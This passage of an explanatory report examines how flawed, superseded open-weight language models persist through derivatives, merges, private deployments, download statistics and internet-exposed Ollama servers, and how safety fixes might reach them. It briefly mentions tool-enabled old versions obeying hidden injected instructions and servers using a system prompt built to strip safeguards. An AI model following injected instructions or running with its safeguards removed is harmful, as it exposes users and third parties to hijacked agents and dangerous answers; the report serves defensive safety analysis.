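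*EnchTable* (2025) describes a diff vector of this kind that needs no information about the derivative's task. *SafeGene* (2026) describes an adapter that can be reused across derivatives within one model family. The adapter lowered attack success while maintaining the derivatives' accuracy on their own tasks. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a method in which the owner copies the base model's tendency to refuse into the derivative's weights.

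*Safety Direction Adapter* reports results for public models that its authors did not help make. Its patch raised the average safety score of the Llama group by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points the group had lost. Extracting the patch from the base model took one or two minutes on a single processor. The team tested the patch only with fixed lists of prompts, not with attacks adapted to it.

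All of these methods restore refusals in general. If the old base refused most dangerous requests but complied with one kind, copying its tendency to refuse might not fix that flaw. To test a specific repair, a researcher would need an old base with a known flaw, its repaired successor and several derivatives, and would measure attack success and task performance for the old derivatives, those with the transferred fix and those that were retrained. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the owner of a derivative has to treat every transferred fix as unproven and check whether the reported failure still occurs in the finished model.

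### Finding the affected derivatives

A fix can reach derivatives only if their makers hear about it. The developer's best tool for finding derivatives is the `base_model` line in the settings at the top of their model cards, which gives the name of the parent's repository. Hugging Face uses this line to display the parent on the derivative's page, and anyone can use it to find the fine-tuned models, adapters, quantized copies and merges whose cards list a particular base.

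If Meta repaired Llama 3.1 8B, it could collect these lists, rank the derivatives by downloads and post a notice on the pages of the most downloaded ones. It would then have to repeat the search for each derivative, because someone may have fine-tuned or quantized it in turn, and the resulting model's card may list only that derivative as its base model.

A list of derivatives built from the `base_model` line would be incomplete, because the line is optional and Hugging Face does not check it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the models on the site documented no parent. Some of those models had no parent to name, so the share of derivatives with a missing label is unknown. The site had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, so even a small share would leave many models off the list.

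Some of the missing information is elsewhere in the repository. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) gives examples of models whose parent is listed only in the model card or only in a configuration file. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) describes combining several fields to reconstruct family relationships.

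The text of a derivative's model card can also help identify its parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that collected every model name in the card, with the `base_model` line removed. The correct parent was among the names in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. This method may be less useful further down a family tree, since *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that model cards tend to become shorter and rely more on templates.

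Even a correct label identifies only the repository, not the revision, so it can't show which of the two sets of Phi-3 Mini weights a derivative came from. Recording the exact revision in the model card would solve this.

### Merged models

The maker of a merge can list all its parents in `base_model`, but the list does not include how much of each went into the result. The algebra shows why this matters. Suppose someone averages two derivatives of the same flawed base, B0 + d and B0 + e, where e is the second derivative's fine-tuning. The result is

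½(B0 + d) + ½(B0 + e) = B0 + ½d + ½e.

Averaging halves each parent's fine-tuning but keeps all of B0, so it doesn't dilute the base model's flaw. If one parent came from the repaired base instead, the merge would contain half of u. In the one-number example, ignoring the two fine-tunings, the score would be 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, just short of a refusal. A merged model can therefore still have the flaw even if one of its listed parents is a repaired model.

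Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that can estimate the proportions in which models were merged from the merged model's weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100–300 megabytes of sampled weights, instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes, and compares them with the weights at the same positions in known models. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the actual proportions. It can also match quantized copies to their parents. In a test on 15 real models, it identified the correct parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates and made no false matches.

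When two bases are very similar, the tool may be unable to tell which one a derivative came from. The inventors cite a fine-tuned model that matches both Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.3. A small repair would leave B0 and B1 even closer than those two, so a developer might learn that a model belongs to the Llama 3.1 family without learning whether it has the fix. Testing the model on the reported request would be a more direct way to find out.

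### Private models

The customer-letters company never uploaded its model to Hugging Face, so Meta can't find it through metadata or by examining its weights. The company's customers can reach the assistant only through a paid interface, and they may not know it is based on Llama unless the company tells them.

Ogawa and colleagues propose a way to trace such models without seeing the weights. A child model still gives its parent's training examples higher probabilities than an unrelated model would. In experiments with 25 small family trees, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the actual training examples. Guessing in a tree of seven models would have been right about 17% of the time.

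This method could help a customer who already suspects that a product is built on a flawed base model. But the customer would need an interface that returns the model's probabilities, a list of the tasks used in fine-tuning, and access to all the models in the family tree. The method doesn't cover merged models, and it can't help Meta discover a product it has never heard of.

For private derivatives, the owner has to start the search. The customer-letters company knows, or should know, which base model it used, and can check that model's page for a notice. A buyer could require in the contract that the supplier name the base model and revision and report any published flaw within a fixed time.

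## Measuring how much superseded versions are still used

Nobody can count every copy of a superseded version, because the customer-letters company's assistant and a model on someone's laptop leave no public trace. Researchers have four partial measures.

| What researchers count | What it captures | What it misses or inflates |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from a repository | Requests for the model's files | Automated tests inflate it, while a large private deployment may count once |
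| New derivatives | People who choose the model as a starting point | Private and unlabelled derivatives, and everyone who runs the model unchanged |
| Tokens served by hosts | Text that the model actually read or wrote | People who run their own copy or use a host outside the sample |
| Servers visible on the internet | Copies installed on particular machines | Machines closed to outsiders, and whether anyone uses the installed copy |

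### What counts as a download

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Its counts, like Hugging Face's own, measure requests rather than people.

Many programs load a small model every time someone tests a change to their code. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a tiny model that hardly anyone uses. By contrast, a company that downloads a model once and copies it to 1,000 of its own servers could add just one download to the count.

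Longpre and colleagues try to remove the automated traffic. They count at most one download per user per day, and for many of their results they ignore downloads more than a year after a model was created. The second rule suits a study of which models are popular, but it removes much of the evidence about superseded versions. For example, it would drop every download of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 after December 2024.

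The researchers justify the rule by saying that outdated software keeps fetching models from before 2023 without any meaningful use. That is convincing for a model like OPT-125M but less so for DeepSeek-R1, because few people would load hundreds of gigabytes of weights just to test their code. Lambert and Brand also expect automated requests to inflate the counts of small models most.

Official counts also leave out copies in other people's repositories. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. The laptop's owner, who uses a volunteer's copy, would not appear in the official total.

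The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an AI-written analysis, credits each download to the developer of the original base model. By that count, repositories from other accounts received 38% of Qwen's downloads in September 2026, 70% of Mistral's and 8% of OpenAI's. Comparing downloads from the old and new versions' official repositories gives the wrong ratio if people who want one version use volunteers' copies more often than people who want the other.

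This choice can greatly change the total. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, while Lambert and Brand count 476 million for the whole Llama family up to March 2026. The first figure probably includes other people's copies of the models.

Hugging Face also gives a single download count per repository for all revisions. The count for Phi-3 Mini therefore can't show how many people still download the weights that Microsoft replaced in June 2024.

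### Older and newer versions compared

Lambert and Brand published all-time totals for the most downloaded models as of 23 May 2026. The table compares six pairs from their lists. Each daily average is the model's total divided by the number of days since its release.

| Older and newer version | Total downloads, in millions | Time between releases | Average downloads per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and R1-0528 | 24.8 and 8.8 | 4 months | 51,000 and 24,000 |
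| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and v0.3 | 58.7 and 31.3 | 5 months | 66,000 and 43,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 21.6 and 11.9 | 4½ months | 32,000 and 22,000 |
| Mistral Large 2407 and 2411 | 5.0 and 4.9 | 4 months | 7,500 and 8,900 |
| Qwen3-4B and its 2507 Instruct update | 46.3 and 44.5 | 3 months | 119,000 and 153,000 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.0 and 152.4 | 3 months | 55,000 and 228,000 |

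In the first three pairs, the older version has a higher daily average and about twice as many total downloads as the newer one, or nearly three times as many in R1's case. In the other three, the newer version has the higher daily average, although two of the older versions still have slightly more total downloads.

The figures for the Qwen pair understate how many people moved to the update, because the table leaves out the separate Thinking version. Someone who switched from Qwen3-4B to that version would be counted as leaving the old model but not as adopting the new one.

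Llama 3.1 8B has the most downloads in the table. Meta never released a newer Llama of that size, so these downloads aren't evidence that people refused to upgrade, but they do measure how many requests were still going to a model that Meta was unlikely to repair.

### Why totals favour older versions

R1 was available for four months before R1-0528 came out. The daily averages don't fully correct for this, because downloads aren't spread evenly over time. Hugging Face (2026) reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. R1's launch drew unusual attention, so a large part of its download total could date from early 2025.

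Growth in the whole field has the opposite effect. Lambert and Brand's total for all the models they track rose from 339 million downloads in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026, so about five-sixths of the downloads came in those twelve months. The real growth may have been somewhat smaller, because they filtered out unusual spikes only in the data up to July 2025. Even so, a version released in 2023 may have received most of its downloads long after its replacement appeared.

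A fairer comparison would start both counts on the day the replacement came out:

old version's downloads since the replacement = its total now − its total on the replacement's release date.

If R1 had reached 12 million downloads by 28 May 2025, when R1-0528 came out, it would have received another 12.8 million by the following May, compared with 8.8 million for R1-0528. If R1 had reached 18 million, it would have received only 6.8 million more, fewer than R1-0528. The two versions would have received equal downloads over that year if R1 had reached 16 million, or about 65% of its total, in its first four months.

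In some cases, the older version's lead in total downloads is probably too large to be explained by its head start, but the totals alone can't confirm this. If Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and its replacement have been downloaded equally often since the replacement's release, v0.2 must have received 47% of its downloads in the five months before that release. For Llama 3.1 70B, the equivalent figure is 45% in four and a half months. Either share is possible after a strong launch.

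Public download histories could answer the question. Longpre and colleagues released weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025, a period that includes R1-0528's release. But these records leave out repeated downloads, so subtracting their figure for R1 from Lambert and Brand's total would mix two kinds of count. Another public dataset, Model Pulse, gives a daily record of Hugging Face's 30-day download count for each actively used model. A researcher could add up R1's counts at 30-day intervals, starting 30 days after the update, and do the same for R1-0528. The Stochastic Parrot notes that Hugging Face sometimes records delayed downloads all on one day, which complicates this method.

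Alibaba released Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, in October 2025 as the successor to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Hugging Face's all-time download count for the older model rose from 43.0 million on 26 January 2026 to 64.6 million on 23 May. The older model was therefore downloaded at least 21.6 million times after its successor came out, a third of its total.

Qwen3-VL-8B was not among the ten most downloaded models of its size in May. The tenth had 30.2 million, so Qwen3-VL-8B can't have had more than that. The older model's share of the pair's downloads between January and May was therefore at least

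21.6 / (21.6 + 30.2) ≈ 42%.

The true share could be much higher, since some of the successor's downloads came before January. This pair spans two generations, and people may be slower to change generations than to install a point release. But the old model was still in heavy demand several months after its replacement appeared, which a head start can't explain.

Lambert and Brand correct for age in another way. Their Relative Adoption Metric divides a model's downloads a fixed number of days after release by the tenth-highest count for models of its size at the same age. This is a good test of how well a new version launched, but it doesn't show how many people still use the version it replaced.

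The metric can also show how suddenly a total changes. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 16 million downloads by 23 May 2026, nearly as many as the original V3's 16.5 million, despite coming out almost a year later. But 90 days after release, it was still below the tenth-place count. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 9.55 times that count at the same age and 11.7 million downloads in total by May, so the tenth-place count was at most about 1.2 million. V3.2 must therefore have received more than 14 million downloads in the next three months. Such a late surge could mean a few large users or automated systems adopted it, so a new version's total can be misleading too.

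Anyone can do a quick check by comparing both versions' 30-day download counts on the same day. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, lists the 30-day and all-time counts side by side. The older version's head start doesn't affect the 30-day count, but automated requests still do, and a new release's count may be temporarily high because it has just launched.

### The most downloaded models of 2026

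Hugging Face published *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* in August. According to The AI Wire's summary, none of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. Some of those 13 may be older, because Hugging Face gives the same March 2022 date to every repository created before it began recording creation dates.

The ranking covers downloads during the first seven months of 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, so downloads from earlier years don't explain the result. A model released in June had only a few weeks to accumulate downloads, but models released in January had most of the period, and none of those made the list either.

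One of the leading models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, received about 1.55 billion downloads in the seven months. It turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search program can find text with a similar meaning. theCUBE Research attributes such figures to small, stable models that companies have built into continuously running programs. These programs keep requesting a model that someone chose years ago.

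This is good evidence that software keeps fetching an old model until somebody changes the code, but much weaker evidence about unrepaired safety flaws. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 doesn't write text, so it can't give anyone a poison recipe, and the developer of an old model hasn't necessarily published a fix. Meta's original Prompt Guard, with its millions of monthly downloads, is more worrying because it had a known fault and a replacement.

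### Llama among renters and model builders

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, records how many tokens each model processes. This token count is closer to real use than a download count. In OpenRouter's data, Llama's share of the tokens processed by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

The zero means only that no Llama model reached the top ten, because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for just the ten most used open models each month. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter but decided against using it because they found its selection of models and its user base limited, and its figures skewed towards models that people can't rent elsewhere. Llama is available from most large cloud hosts, so OpenRouter probably understates its use.

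OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a name in their code, and they do so quickly. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the tokens in January 2026. DeepSeek's share fell from as much as 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% the following January. However, these figures group models by company, so they can't show how many customers moved from R1 to R1-0528.

People who fine-tune models left Llama more slowly. Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of new derivatives fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. They counted only derivatives that had more than five downloads and whose model cards named a base model, and they excluded copies repackaged for local use. Some junk remained in their figures, including spam that distorted the result for June 2024.

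A new derivative is stronger evidence than a download that someone chose a model deliberately, because they had to pick it as a base and train it. Llama 4 is too large for most people to fine-tune, so most of the Llama derivatives uploaded in early 2026 probably started from models released in 2024. Each derivative can inherit its base model's flaws, so the number of affected models can keep growing after the developer has released a newer version.

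A company's share of downloads can also fall while the number of people using its models barely changes. By The Stochastic Parrot's count, monthly downloads of Meta's language models and their derivatives fell by about a fifth between September 2025 and September 2026, from 50.7 million to 40.8 million. Meta's share fell much further, to 4.6%, because total downloads almost tripled. Someone deciding whether a flaw in Llama still matters therefore needs the number of downloads rather than the share, which is useful to investors judging which company is winning.

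Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, also counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, which implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives. The owner of each derivative would have to carry over any fix. Many of these models probably have almost no users, since 85.6% of all models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Notices to the owners of the most popular derivatives should therefore reach most downstream users.

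### Ollama servers open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers* describes a search for Ollama servers open to the internet by SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 servers in 130 countries.

About 36% of these servers appeared only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. This persistent group of about 23,000 servers is a better guide to continuing use than the total number of servers. The total may also count some machines more than once, because home internet addresses can change.

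The leading model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order, whether the researchers counted observations, servers or days each server was visible. At first sight, the counts suggest that tens of thousands of people were still running Qwen2, which Alibaba released in June 2024 and replaced with Qwen2.5 that September.

The labels probably name architectures instead. Ollama reads a model's family from a field in the model file that tells the software which architecture to use. Hugging Face has a similar tag. For example, *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* lists QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from March 2025, with the tag "qwen2".

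"Qwen2" can therefore include Qwen2.5, QwQ and the smaller models that DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5. "Llama" is broader and can include everything from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3, as well as Mistral 7B, which uses the same architecture label. A server that moved from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 would look the same in the rankings.

The labels do separate some generations. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have their own architecture names, and both came out in spring 2025, in the early months of the scan. The high rankings of Qwen2 and Gemma2 therefore suggest that the previous generations remained widely installed for much of the year.

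Installed models aren't always in use, and old versions may just be taking up disk space. The average server had three models in March and four by the end of the year, which suggests that owners add new models without deleting the old ones. SentinelLABS found that servers on home networks tended to have more models but were less likely to be running one at the time of the scan.

A future scan could identify exact versions, because Ollama also reports a hash for each installed model, which researchers could match to known files. They could then count, for example, how many servers have the January version of DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model and how many have the May version. The count would still cover only people who leave their servers open, and they may be less careful about updates than other users.

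### From continued use to harm

A simple calculation shows what researchers would need to know to estimate the harm from old versions. Suppose 10,000 copies of Llama 3.1 8B each receive 1,000 requests a month, and one request in 100,000 asks for the poison recipe. That makes 100 requests for the recipe. If the old version answers 40% of them and a repaired version would answer 10%, upgrading every copy would prevent

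100 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 30

harmful answers a month. If only one request in a million asked for the recipe, upgrading would prevent three. None of the four measures can distinguish these cases, because none of them records what people ask or how the model responds. Many of the people who do ask may also keep the old version on purpose, so a fix would prevent fewer answers than the calculation suggests.

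An old version that follows hidden instructions could do real damage if it can call tools. More than 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS scan advertised tool calling, and strangers could send requests to them. But the researchers did not test how often the models obeyed hidden instructions, and the family labels can't show which servers had a version with a known weakness. At least 201 servers used a standard system prompt designed to remove safeguards, and their owners would be unlikely to install a version that refuses more.

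Some old versions are safer than their replacements, as Mitra found with Gemma 2 and CAISI found with DeepSeek-R1-0528. The number of people using old versions therefore doesn't measure how many people are at greater risk.

The evidence that people keep using superseded versions is strong, though each measure has problems. Qwen2.5-VL-7B received millions of downloads after its successor came out, and people were still building on Llama long after Meta's last release. Developers should therefore expect a flaw in a popular model to remain in use for years, and keep warnings and repairs available for old versions as well as the current one.

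To measure harm, researchers would need reports of hijacked agents or dangerous answers to identify the exact revision of the model and any filter in front of it. They could then test whether the developer's newer version would have resisted the same attack. With enough of these reports, they could estimate how many incidents an upgrade would have prevented, which they can't do from download counts.
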